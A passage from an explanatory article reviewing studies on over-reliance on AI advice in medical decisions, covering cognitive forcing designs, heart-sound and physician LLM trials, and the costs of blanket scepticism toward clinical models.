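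Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to make a decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient. The middle row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | With cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
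| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse in those cases than people without an AI. They also seem to have lost some of the benefit of good advice, so their overall accuracy barely changed. The three designs didn't differ significantly. Some participants who saw the advice immediately also got a message when the AI was uncertain, but this didn't help significantly, which gives some reason to doubt that DITTO's confidence intervals would prevent overtrust.

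*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) interprets forcing as a change in how much mental effort people have to spend, which they weigh against the benefits. This suggests that making answers easier to check could also reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Mined rules don't meet that condition, since an oncologist can't verify them from a single patient's record.

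### Trials with physicians

Forcing has worked less well in medicine. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested forcing with 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students. Each person classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first, and the other half had to give their own answer before seeing it. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the second ten, 50% on the third ten, and 0% on the last ten.

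Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, people who decided before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, those who decided first ended up agreeing with it the other 48% of the time.

The averages and spreads in the paper give a 95% confidence interval for the effect of deciding first in the last block that runs from about 2 points better to 27 points worse, so we can't conclude that deciding first made things worse. The last block was also unusual because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and their pictures. Still, the result makes a large benefit unlikely under those conditions.

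A loss of confidence may help explain why forcing failed. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, the accuracy of first answers stayed stable across the blocks, but participants' confidence in them fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

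Clinicians trained in AI can still trust a model too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, a language model's wrong recommendations misled physicians who had received such training.

Some of the same researchers have since had more success with a warning about each case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on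 diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging result for the approach that Marai and colleagues recommend, because the physicians didn't have to explore anything. The traffic light also gave them a judgement about the recommendation itself, whereas DITTO's thumb only shows how typical the patient is, and a typical patient can still get bad advice.

The trial probably overstates how well the traffic light works, though. Other language models may easily notice an error planted in ChatGPT's answer, but they could share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. DITTO would have the same problem if several models learned from the same MD Anderson records. The 7.6 points cover all six cases, so they don't show whether the cues also made physicians doubt some correct recommendations.

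### What scepticism costs

Whether a remedy helps overall depends on how often the model is right. The change in the share of correct decisions is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,g - a\,l$$

where a is the share of advice that is right, g is the gain in accuracy when the advice is wrong, and l is the loss when it is right. In the meal experiment, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on wrong advice and lowered it by about 5 points on right advice. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the net gain is 0.25 × 19 − 0.75 × 5, or 1 point. If the effects were the same for a model that is right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall by 3.8 points.

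In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI was right 90% of the time, but the people using it were right only 81% of the time because they overruled some good advice. So it makes little sense to encourage the same scepticism towards every model. A survival model with an AUC near 0.6 calls for much more of it than a well-tested calculator. Wrongly withholding chemotherapy and giving it unnecessarily also harm patients in different ways, so one mistake may be more serious than the other.

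Clinicians also have to accept an interface meant to keep them from trusting a model too much. Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex, and that the people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose an interface by satisfaction scores could therefore pick the one that protects patients least. Many DITTO users found the additional features distracting. The team still shows every model's prediction at first and lets users switch some off, because it considers a single prediction a questionable compromise.

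Forcing may also help people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helps others. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking chose the best ingredient and replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% wasn't statistically significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount at the easier task of finding the right ingredient, so the difference in benefit may not be large. Doctors have all completed demanding training, but they may not want to think hard about software at the end of a clinic.

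Writing down a decision before opening the model would take a doctor a minute or so. That time is probably a smaller obstacle in head and neck cancer than elsewhere, because doctors choose a patient's treatment once, or a few times, and the treatment lasts for weeks. A radiologist who reads dozens of scans a day would have to spend that minute on every scan.

Some errors are also hidden from a single clinician, whatever the interface displays. An oncologist who uses a model to predict late dry mouth must wait at least six months to learn whether a prediction was right, and will see only some of the patients the model was wrong about. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a failing model, because they can monitor its results across many patients. They could then warn clinicians or withdraw the model, which would be safer than relying on each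 doctor to become suspicious.
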